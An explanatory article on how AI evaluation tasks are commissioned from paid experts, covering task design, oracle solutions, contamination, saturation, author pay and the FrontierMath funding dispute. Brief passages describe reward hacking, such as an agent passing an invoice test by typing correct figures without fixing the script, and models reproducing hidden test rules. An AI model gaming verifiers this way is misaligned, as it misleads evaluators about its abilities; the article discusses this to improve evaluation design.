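# Paying experts to write AI evaluation tasks: authoring, oracle solutions and the limits of scale

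## What a commissioned evaluation task is and why evaluators pay for one

An evaluation task is one unit of a test for an AI system. It consists of instructions, the materials or computer environment to work in, and a way to grade the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Many benchmarks draw their tasks from exams, encyclopedia articles or public code, but the organisations that build them increasingly commission tasks, paying engineers, accountants, lawyers or scientists to write new ones. The quality of the tasks also matters outside research. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company bases its deployment and safety decisions partly on benchmark results, so a faulty task can distort a judgment about whether a model is fit for release.

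People use these terms slightly differently. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and runs several attempts at each one because a model's output changes from run to run. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task plus a metric that together stand in for some ability. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a short word problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Because nobody observes the ability directly, a high score on bookkeeping tasks is evidence of bookkeeping skill only to the extent that the tasks resemble the job. Fewer than one in ten of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

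### The parts of a task

Many recent tasks test agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer on their own over many steps. These tasks need more supporting material than a question with a short answer, because the author also has to supply an environment. This is usually a container, a packaged set of software and files that starts in the same state every time. The second edition of Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of agents that work through a text-only command line, has 89 hand-crafted tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a worked solution.

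Suppose a small design studio bills its clients with a script that reads a spreadsheet of hours and writes one invoice per client. In March the script stops halfway because a new client has an accent in its name, and some of the invoices it has written are off by a cent. A bookkeeper who has seen similar problems turns this into an evaluation task. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists what a task must specify: the objective, the constraints, the resources, the permissions and the conditions for valid completion. Here a few lines are enough. The agent must repair the script, write one invoice per client to a given folder, compute the 20% tax on the invoice total rather than line by line, and leave the spreadsheet unchanged. It gets the broken script, the March spreadsheet and two correct invoices from February. A time limit of, say, thirty minutes stops an agent that keeps repeating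 the same steps without progress.

The agent does not see the rest of the package. The oracle solution is a worked solution supplied with the task, here a corrected script that differs from the broken one in perhaps ten lines. The verifier is the program, usually a set of tests, that determines whether a submitted result passes. One test might use a client with three items of $10.02 each. Tax rounded on each line comes to $6.00, while tax on the total of $30.06 comes to $6.01, so a script that still rounds in the wrong place fails by a cent. Another test compares the spreadsheet with the original. It would also be wise to run the repaired script on April's hours, which the agent has never had, because otherwise an agent could pass by typing the right March figures into the invoices.

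Published task packages have much the same structure. *Meta-Task* (2026) prescribes separate folders for the environment, the solution and the tests, with a test script that records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *SkillsBench* (2026) accepts a task only if its oracle solution fully passes the verifier.

A test script can't grade every part of a job. Suppose the studio also needs a note to the client who got the wrong bill. A script can't tell whether the note is tactful, so the task author writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a human or a model uses to grade the work. The criteria might include whether the note gives the corrected amount and whether it explains how the error arose.

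The agent reads only a small part of what a task's author has to produce. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by practising software engineers, each a request for a change to a real open-source project. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. Each task also has its own grader.

### Where tasks come from

A benchmark builder can take tasks from existing material, commission them from people, or have a model generate them. Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers up to 2024 and found newly handcrafted items in 43.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, data from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, exams and other existing sources in 38.2%, and model-generated items in 31.2%. Only a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. "Handcrafted" includes items that researchers wrote themselves, so the 43.3% is not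 a count of benchmarks with hired authors.

Evaluation tasks cost less to build from existing material, because someone has already written it for another purpose. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples: MedQA draws on medical board exams, FinQA on company earnings reports, and SWE-bench on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults in it. Each SWE-bench task pairs a fault report with the code change that fixed it. An AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own fix passes the task's tests.

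Programmers wrote those reports and tests for one another, so the tests often require details that the reports leave out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one SWE-bench problem in which the original programmer happened to add a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the fault report never mentions it, so a working repair that uses a different name fails. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor whose tasks also come from repository histories, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. It now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models.

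In principle, commissioned tasks avoid that mismatch because the author writes the request, the solution and the tests to fit together. They can also cover work that never appears in public. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that use ordinary desktop software, notes that companies rarely share their real workflows, which often involve sensitive data or in-house tools. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs and built around authentic files, and 120 tasks passed review.

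Because "people are expensive," as Costello and colleagues put it, most human-made test sets are only just large enough to show a difference between systems. The larger exceptions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, took thousands or tens of thousands of hours of labour. Costello and colleagues' own test set, SFBench, has only 197 scientific claims, which materials scientists judged for feasibility.

Evaluators who pay for expert tasks give up some precision for realism, because scores from a small set of tasks are noisier. For a model that passes 60% of 120 tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 120, or about 4.5 percentage points. If the scores of two such models are treated as independent, the scores have to differ by about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 questions, the required gap would be less than 1.5 points.

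AI can generate tasks quickly, but their quality is less certain. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) reports a benchmark of 100 test cases, made largely by an AI agent in four to five days, including one or two days of human review. About a tenth of the cases needed replacing. The subject suited this approach because a program can check the answers exactly. For other subjects, the quality of a generated task depends on the generator, and Costello and colleagues warn that a model working from memory will build its own errors into the test.

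OSWorld 2.0 supports the same conclusion for office work. Its developers asked a language model for task ideas and got unrealistic input files, shallow workflows that strung unrelated operations together, and designs open to reward hacking (passing the verifier without doing the task). They kept the model as a source of ideas, but about 90% of the final tasks came from their own brainstorming and from human annotators. Many other projects now divide the writing between people and models.

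### From crowd questions to hours of work

Ten years ago the emphasis was on volume. SQuAD, a 2016 reading test, had 100,000 question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia, and its 2018 successor added over 50,000 unanswerable questions written by crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online for small payments. GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A of 2023, was much smaller, with 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 39%. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert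 checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. By 2025 and 2026 attention had moved from questions to long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks such as repairing a robot's mapping software or auditing a dataset, which take hundreds of steps and up to several hours. APEX-Agents, which Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* describes as joint work by the company's hired experts and industry partners, consists of multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting.

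Evaluators keep paying for new tasks mainly because of saturation, where scores are too high to leave much room to compare strong models, and contamination, where models have already seen the questions. GPQA has both problems. The best score on Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 94.2%, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that one public model could reproduce 34.6% of the main question set word for word, with the answers.

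### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a task, its solution or a close variant in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways it happens. Developers may collect training text from the web in bulk and pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems. They may also fine-tune on exercises that resemble the test, or include the test on purpose. Accidental contamination is hard to prevent because, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, people soon copy a new benchmark into other repositories, forums and datasets.

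OpenAI compares the effect to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. OpenAI tested three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google, by giving them hints about problems in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems.

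*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter check on four public base models, which are models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model produced all of it, including any options and the reference answer, and none of it had been in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When every leaked item was marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. That correction is harsh, since a model can be able to solve a problem it has memorized, but the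 reversal shows how much leaderboard rankings can depend on leaked questions.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high on it that their results no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation using the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores. Dividing that gap by its standard error gives R, and the saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap vanishes. The paper calls saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 reached that level. This count depends heavily on the formula, which deliberately discounts large test sets. Without the discount, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, although their ranking hardly changes.

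Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. This suggests that expert-written tasks last longer, which is a reason to pay for them, but the evidence is inconclusive because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four private sets.

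Finer grading can also be a cheaper remedy for saturation than new tasks. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored past runs of eight benchmarks and traced much of the apparent saturation to pass/fail grading. On ALE-Bench, which is built on programming contests, the ten best agents tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores separate them. Finer grading can keep a task useful for longer if its result is a quantity such as speed or profit. It doesn't help if the task's solution is already in the training data, so contamination is a stronger reason than saturation to commission new tasks.

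### What the money buys

OpenAI calls having domain experts write tasks privately "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Steunebrink (2026) also argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* that domain experts should write benchmark tasks or at least specify them, though he draws partly on experience of building such benchmarks.

A new task stops being new once it circulates. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions call for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but give no vocal ranges, although the hidden tests check them. When the researchers prompted the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges correctly. Under this kind of prompting, an automatic judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's responses on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. Some of those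 responses may be good guesses, but four exact ranges are hard to explain that way.

Evaluators respond by publishing fewer tasks. Pigott released 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, with their environments and graders, and held back the rest. Outsiders can check those 24 for faults but must take the quality of the other 76 largely on trust.

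## How task authors are recruited and paid

Evaluators pay a bounty for each task they accept, hire experts by the hour, offer prizes, give authors credit on a research paper, or buy existing work. The choice affects who applies and where they put their effort. An author who earns a fixed sum per accepted task is paid nothing for failed attempts, whereas an hourly contract covers the time spent on them.

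### METR's task bounty

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI agents, ran a public bounty for tasks in 2023 and 2024, with detailed published terms. It wanted early warning of dangerous abilities, such as an agent copying itself onto a new server, but most of the tasks it asked for were ordinary professional work. It reasoned that if an agent can finish multi-day expert projects in many fields, it is hard to show that the agent is safe by ruling out one threat at a time. According to METR's *Bounty*, each task had to take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally some would take more than 20.

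METR paid for work at three stages. Anyone whose idea METR developed into a full specification got a 10% chance of $200, worth $20 on average. A good specification earned $200. It had to describe the environment, the prompt, the steps to a solution, the scoring, and the time and cost for a human to do the task. METR paid more for implementations, which were working task folders with documentation.

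From February 2024, METR priced an implementation at three times the estimated cost of having a human complete the task, plus a percentage bonus. In METR's example, a task that takes an experienced software engineer 10 hours at $100 an hour has a base price of $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50% bonus. The bonus depended on how well the task covered an important ability that METR's other tasks missed, how simple it was to set up, and how unlikely a model was to have memorised it. A task that closely resembled existing ones, or had a solution online, would probably get no bonus. METR set the price when it approved the specification, so authors knew what they would earn before they started building.

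Under this rule, pay depends on the length of the task, so a 20-hour task earns twice as much as a 10-hour task even if both take the same amount of work to build. This encouraged authors to write long tasks, which METR wanted most because it could often make an easier version of a hard task by adding guidance or dropping requirements.

Whether the bounty paid well is harder to judge, because it depends on how long the author worked and whether METR accepted the task. If the author of the $3,000 task pays a tester $1,000 for ten hours of work, $2,000 remains. An author who needs 20 hours to build and document the task then earns $100 an hour, the same as the engineer's wage in the example. At 40 hours, the rate falls to $50. If METR rejects the task, the author earns nothing for the work.

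METR required somebody else, with no inside knowledge of the solution, to work through the task first, so the author could not save the tester's share of the payment by skipping the test. METR's *Quality Assurance* calls for a tester with real skill in the field, such as a few years of programming experience for a software task. The tester worked with the same files, software and restrictions that the AI agent would have, logged progress about every half hour, paused the timer for breaks, and then answered a set of review questions. METR wanted the test to catch missing files, ambiguous instructions, scoring bugs and accidental shortcuts. It considered this checking the main difficulty in judging a submission and expected it to take a substantial fraction of the total labour. The author also had to supply a step-by-step walkthrough, a scoring guide and at least five sample results of varying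 quality.

METR allowed two exceptions to full testing. If the author had once completed the task as a homework assignment, that had already shown whether the instructions were clear and how long the work took, so only the technical setup needed testing. For very long tasks, the tester could read the materials, outline an approach, work with hints or partial solutions, and then estimate how long a full attempt would take. The second exception is understandable, but it means that the most expensive tasks could receive the least testing.

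The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. The task author found the tester, the two split the bounty however they liked, and neither earned anything unless METR accepted the task, so the tester had a reason to be lenient. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by a person who wrote a task for METR in April 2024, describes recruiting and managing a tester this way. The contributor fully trusted the tester but was uneasy about the incentives, since both people earned more if the tester reported more hours.

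METR later simplified its pricing to a flat rate. The *Introduction* to its task guide offers $300 for each hour that a professional would need, and possibly more for particularly valuable tasks. This matches the earlier base price for work at $100 an hour, but is lower for more expensive specialists. A task needing ten hours from a $200-an-hour expert would have earned $6,000 under the earlier rule and $3,000 under the flat one, so the change favoured software over fields such as law. METR reported paying over $100,000 in total. At $300 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about 33 tasks of ten hours each.

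METR closed the programme to new submissions on 18 November 2024. *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but it invites people to apply for contract work on tasks instead. Cost may have played a part. In a reply to the contributor's post, a METR researcher called making good tasks from scratch "very expensive" and put the cost of timed human attempts alone at more than $150,000.

The contract work is now a regular role, which METR advertised in 2026 as *Task Development Engineer*. The role is for remote contractors with several years of software engineering experience, who write new tasks, check that existing ones are solvable and correctly specified, and attempt tasks in their own field. With a pool of contractors, METR can choose who checks whose task, whereas under the bounty the author had to find a checker privately.

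### Buying past work

METR also tried buying problems that people already had. In a separate call for "gnarly bugs", it offered the greater of $60 an hour or $200 for each hard debugging example. It asked sellers how many hours they had needed to get the code from its original state into the required format, so the payment didn't cover any time previously spent hunting the bug.

Paying for tasks adapted from past work encourages people to look through old projects for something they can convert quickly. A bug from such a project is a real difficulty, because it once stumped a programmer who wasn't trying to write a test. But the buyer can only choose from what people happen to have, and a bug from paid work may sit in code that belongs to an employer. Prices can also be lower than METR's. Another project paid $41 for past freelance work.

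In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, gadallon writes that firms in banking, consulting and law are often unwilling to share their data, so AI developers hire their former employees instead. A former banking analyst might fill in complex financial forms, for example, or a lawyer might draft sample documents. The developer gets new material that draws on some of the firm's experience, without having to negotiate with the firm.

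### Credit and prizes

Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, recruited authors by offering co-authorship of its research paper. Authors earn two points for each accepted task under the points system in its *Contributing* guide. Six points make a contributor eligible for co-authorship, so three accepted tasks are enough. Contributors can also earn six points by building an adapter, which lets Terminal-Bench's users run somebody else's test set, or one to six points for engineering work. People with fewer than six points may be mentioned in the acknowledgements. The project leads decide the final list of authors and its order, taking into account points and less tangible contributions.

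Every accepted task earns the same two points, so someone who mainly wants the credit does best by writing three tasks that barely qualify. METR's rule would have rewarded the same person for making one task three times as long. Terminal-Bench relies on its acceptance rules to maintain standards. It rejects tasks that agents can already do, such as changing file permissions, and asks for real problems that the author has struggled with, perhaps for hours or days. The leads' discretion over author order also gives people some reason to do more than the minimum.

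Co-authorship costs the organisers little money, but it appeals to a narrow group. The organisers hoped to submit the paper to a leading machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS. A graduate student in computer science may value being an author on such a paper more than a few hundred dollars, but a tax accountant has little use for it. This narrow appeal probably matters less for a test of command-line skills than it would for a test of bookkeeping, because many people with command-line skills work in or near research.

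Prizes pay authors for doing better than other authors. Humanity's Last Exam offered them for its best questions. A prize can draw many entries from people who already have a good question in mind, and it gives authors a reason to do much better than acceptance requires. Prizes work poorly for long tasks. Suppose an author needs 40 hours to build a task and has a one-in-ten chance of a $4,000 prize. The expected reward is $400, or $10 an hour, and the author will probably get nothing. Professionals with other paid work will usually do that instead.

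### Testing the authors first

Projects that use bounties, points or prizes check quality only after the author has written something. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 professional tasks, ByteDance's Seed research team also checked the authors beforehand. The team found experts through direct registration, referrals from other experts and outside vendors. All the experts had at least three years of practical experience. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences, and about 61% were affiliated with leading Chinese research institutions and specialised universities.

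Candidates first took an exam in their own field, then did a trial assignment under the same instructions as the real project. At least one senior expert reviewed the assignment and could return it for revision or reject it. The two steps test different abilities, because a doctor may know a lot of medicine and still write a vague task. Those who passed got training in the difference between an exam question and a professional task. Each task had to include the work situation, the background material and a description of the required output, and its author also wrote a reference answer.

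No expert could submit more than three tasks, so at least 449 people wrote the 1,346 in the final set. The limit stops a few prolific authors from filling the benchmark with their own habits, or with the practice of a single hospital or law firm. But it also means that the organisers can spread the cost of each examination, trial and training course over three tasks at most, and if authors improve with practice, the organisers lose them just as they get better. Recruitment also favours people with prestigious affiliations. Members of elite universities are easy to verify as experts, but they may not do the everyday work that most lawyers or teachers do.

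### Hourly work on expert platforms

Platforms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake AI and micro1 supply AI companies with professionals who work by the hour. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* describes the jobs as project-based contract work that people can opt into. Job advertisements and news reports usually use "AI training" to cover writing example answers for models to learn from, grading model output and writing evaluation tasks, so most published rates are not specific to task authors. In a December 2026 advertisement reproduced on AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* page, however, Mercor offered $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing geophysics benchmarks based on real mineral exploration data.

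News reports tend to quote the higher figures. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, gives $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on advertised rates for lawyers, physicists and software engineers, and the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure. But in January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor postings for bilingual experts that started at $10 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares public listings from many platforms, using data from the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

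| Type of work | Platform | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | Not specified | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance (open to US residents) | Surge AI | $300 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Medicine and nursing | Handshake AI | $180 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Condensed matter physics | Not specified | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Finance | Mercor | Up to $150 | Fortune |
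| Software engineering | Not specified | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Mathematics and science (open to US residents) | micro1 | $90 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Geophysics benchmarks | Mercor | $80–$90 | AITraining.jobs |
| Bilingual work | Mercor | From $10 | Fortune |

Pay depends about as much on the platform as on the profession. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, Surge AI's median pay is $300, 12.5 times the $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, though, so the two may be hiring for different work.

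These are advertised rates, and what people earn also depends on how many hours they get. According to Fortune, Mercor claimed on its website that it paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. Mercor also says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If these figures are right, it pays out about $14 million a week, or roughly $470 per person, for between five and six hours of work at the average rate. Some people surely work full time and many others hardly at all, but the average participant earns a side income.

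The hours are also unreliable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She had moved into content marketing for the stability, but AI then automated much of it. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her for Mercor, and a few weeks later she got an offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each item took several hours and then went to other workers for review. The managers referred only to "the client", and nobody explained what the material was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that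 it was cancelled.

Katya had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. That second job was grading chatbot conversations, so it is weak evidence of how Mercor prepares its task authors. Her first job, however, consisted of much the same writing as an evaluation task with a rubric.

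Other reports describe similar insecurity. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge and micro1 among the middlemen in a precarious trade where even highly qualified workers paid $150 an hour or more are expendable. Longreads' summary of Dzieza's feature notes that each job lasts only until the machines can imitate it. Futurism cites research led by labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills. That figure covers data workers in general, many of whom earn far less than the experts in the table. Futurism also describes a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who was relying on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour, much more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher.

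Hourly pay is clearly better than a bounty for task quality, because an author can spend an extra afternoon on an awkward test without losing money, and can report that a task doesn't work and still be paid. But it gives authors no particular reason to finish a task or to care whether it passes review, except that careless workers may not get more projects. Buyers try to make up for this with supervision, such as the monitoring software on Katya's computer. Sudden cancellations undermine that effort, because an author who may lose the project tomorrow has little reason to spend unpaid time learning the client's standards, and experienced authors who leave take their knowledge of those standards with them.

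### Who owns a task and who may see it

Katya never learned who would use her work. In January 2025, a similar lack of information among authors led to a public dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had commissioned the problems from more than 60 mathematicians. It kept the problems unpublished, and Ars Technica said this was to prevent AI companies from training on them.

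On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented its model o3, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where the best earlier result was 2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only then. Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch AI contractor had complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not been told about the funding. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that summarised the post, the contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the secrecy of the problems. Most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Carina Hong, a mathematics doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her that they didn't know about OpenAI's privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part if they had.

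Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI would keep from it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* calls such ownership typical of commissioned work and adds that Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell the mathematicians.

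A mathematician might gladly write problems for an independent test but refuse to write them for a company that builds the models, or ask for a higher fee. Because of the secrecy clause, contributors could not make that choice. Epoch AI is right that buyers usually own what they commission, and the benchmark needed funding, but neither point answers the contributors' complaint.

A separate issue is how much o3's score proved. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check that. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can benefit from seeing a test. For example, it can compare several versions of a model on the problems and present the best one, or adjust how the model works through them. The holdout set was supposed to settle these doubts, because if a model does about as well on problems its developer has never seen, access to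 the others can't have helped much. But the set did not exist yet in January 2025, as bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noted with a link to a post by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, so nobody could make this comparison when OpenAI announced the 25% score.

Buyers set different terms on confidentiality. Terminal-Bench lets anyone browse its tasks, so contributors know that AI developers can read them too. METR told bounty authors to keep their tasks and solutions off the public web and to avoid AI assistants that might be trained on what they typed, but it had no practical way to enforce this. The contributor who wrote about METR's tasks noted that METR had classified the task as fully private but could hardly have found out if its author had reused the ideas elsewhere.

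## What experts know that public material lacks

The mathematicians who write for FrontierMath and the lawyers who draft documents through Mercor sell expert-owned knowledge, which means the files, past projects and working know-how that a professional has and the public web lacks. The files include spreadsheets, drawings and old correspondence. An expert also knows which figure in a client's file is probably wrong, what the client will complain about, and when a piece of work is ready to send. Evaluators pay for this knowledge because they expect it to raise a task's fidelity, which is how closely the task's inputs, constraints and standard of acceptance match those of the real job.

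That expectation rests on three claims. Experts can supply authentic files, with their awkward constraints. They know the unwritten standard by which people in their field accept or reject work. And because their material was never public, models have not trained on it. These claims can be true separately. A chip designer's files may be authentic but already public on GitHub. The accounts of an invented company are new to every model, but they may look nothing like real accounts.

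### Finished jobs

The surest way to get authentic material is to buy work already done for a client. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They advertised separately for each kind of work they wanted, from 3D animation to mechanical engineering, and hired 358 people, who supplied 550 past projects at an average price of $41. After cleaning these and adding a few dozen pieces from elsewhere, the team had 240 projects. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work as a reference deliverable.

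One client wanted three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the flat around it. The inputs include a metric floor plan with numbered rooms, photographs of the bathroom and a sheet of extra measurements. The brief mentions a door between the living room and the veranda that is on the measurement sheet, and the client wanted the layouts in feet and inches. Someone inventing a flat for a test would probably draw one clean plan in one system of units.

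The freelancers reported that the projects took an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, and cost an average of $633. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They consider the reported hours somewhat realistic because they rise with the reported prices. This is fairly weak evidence because the same person usually reported both and may have calculated one from the other.

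The projects total a little over 6,000 hours of work worth a little over $140,000, or about $23 an hour. At that rate, $41 pays for less than two hours of finding, sorting and explaining old files. Brand and Burnham found the public examples generally reasonable, but they warn that task creators with weak incentives may leave out nuance that an outsider can't know is missing. The finished floor plan is probably least affected, because a client paid full price for it. A freelancer has more reason to skimp on the history around it, such as the call in which the client had second thoughts or the two drafts the client sent back.

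Some freelancers' deliverables contain features that the research team left out of the brief. Evaluators get a note to ignore these features, and an AI system shouldn't produce them. The benchmark's version of the job is therefore narrower than the job the freelancer did, even though every file in it may be real.

### Staged jobs

*APEX-Agents*, the benchmark of assignments in banking, law and consulting, starts from invented projects. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) recruited 256 experts through Mercor, with a median of 11 years' experience. For each project, a team took roles such as partner and analyst, with one expert playing the customer, and worked for 5 to 10 days. In one project, consultants from the fictional NorthPoint Strategy Partners helped a wellness company choose foreign markets. Team members emailed one another, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides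 for the customer.

The 33 resulting "worlds" contain an average of 166 files each. Twenty-two have only fictional organisations, nine put real companies in fictional situations, and two mix real and fictional companies. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only with the files and applications in these worlds. They estimated that a professional would need 1.82 hours per task on average.

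Acting out a project is a good way to get realistic files, because people produce them while doing something else. A spreadsheet from the fifth day will contain leftovers from the second, whereas an author who writes a spreadsheet for a test has to add the mess deliberately. The constraints are harder to reproduce, because a colleague playing the customer has no budget to protect and won't take the business elsewhere if the report is late.

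The task writers also ran drafts on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and used the output to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work, but the risk is clear. Suppose a banker writes ten typical requests and a model handles six of them. If she makes those six more intricate until the model fails, a banker will still have written all ten, but the set will no longer resemble a typical week of her work.

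Brand and Burnham consider the Remote Labor Index more realistic than APEX-Agents because its projects really happened, but they see an advantage in the files that surround each APEX-Agents task. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index comes with only the files it needs, while an APEX-Agents world also contains duplicates and half-finished work on unrelated matters. In one task, an agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, and the same folders hold another client's papers and privacy laws from outside Europe. Nobody knows how closely these constructed files resemble a real law firm's. Providing only the necessary files may also be realistic for freelance work, since freelancers often start with a brief and a few attachments.

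In both benchmarks, the agent gets one written request, works alone and hands in one result, without any conversation. In most offices, a request like the one for the bathroom would prompt a series of questions, and part of an expert's skill is knowing what to ask. Adding better files to the tasks would still leave that skill untested.

### Contributors' own projects

Two other benchmarks ask experts to write tasks based on their own work. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built a website where professionals upload past projects that took them days or weeks. AI tools help each contributor complete the description, input files, choice of software, expected deliverable and grading method. Sun and colleagues want each task to use the programs that people in the field would use, and to be a whole piece of work rather than a single operation. For example, applying a colour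 filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of a different race is acceptable because it requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching.

They also want results that a program can check, so a task based on an expert's real project can end up artificial. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game, because no program can check whether the design is good. They prefer a request to rebuild an existing game, since a script can compare the maps and characters with the original. But game designers are paid mostly to design new games.

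Sun and colleagues say every task comes from a real, completed project, but they also count 530 of the 1,490 tasks as commissioned rather than submitted from outside. A commissioned task may draw on a past job, or an expert may have devised it on request to fill a gap, which would make it more like the tasks in APEX-Agents than those in the Remote Labor Index.

Sun and colleagues' analysis of failures gives some support to the idea that such tasks draw on knowledge that models lack. They classified the failed attempts of one agent, Claude Code running the model Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often improvised a script where a professional would have opened specialised software, which they put down to missing domain knowledge. It may also be that the agent handles scripts better than graphical interfaces,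 and would have avoided the software even if it knew which program to use.

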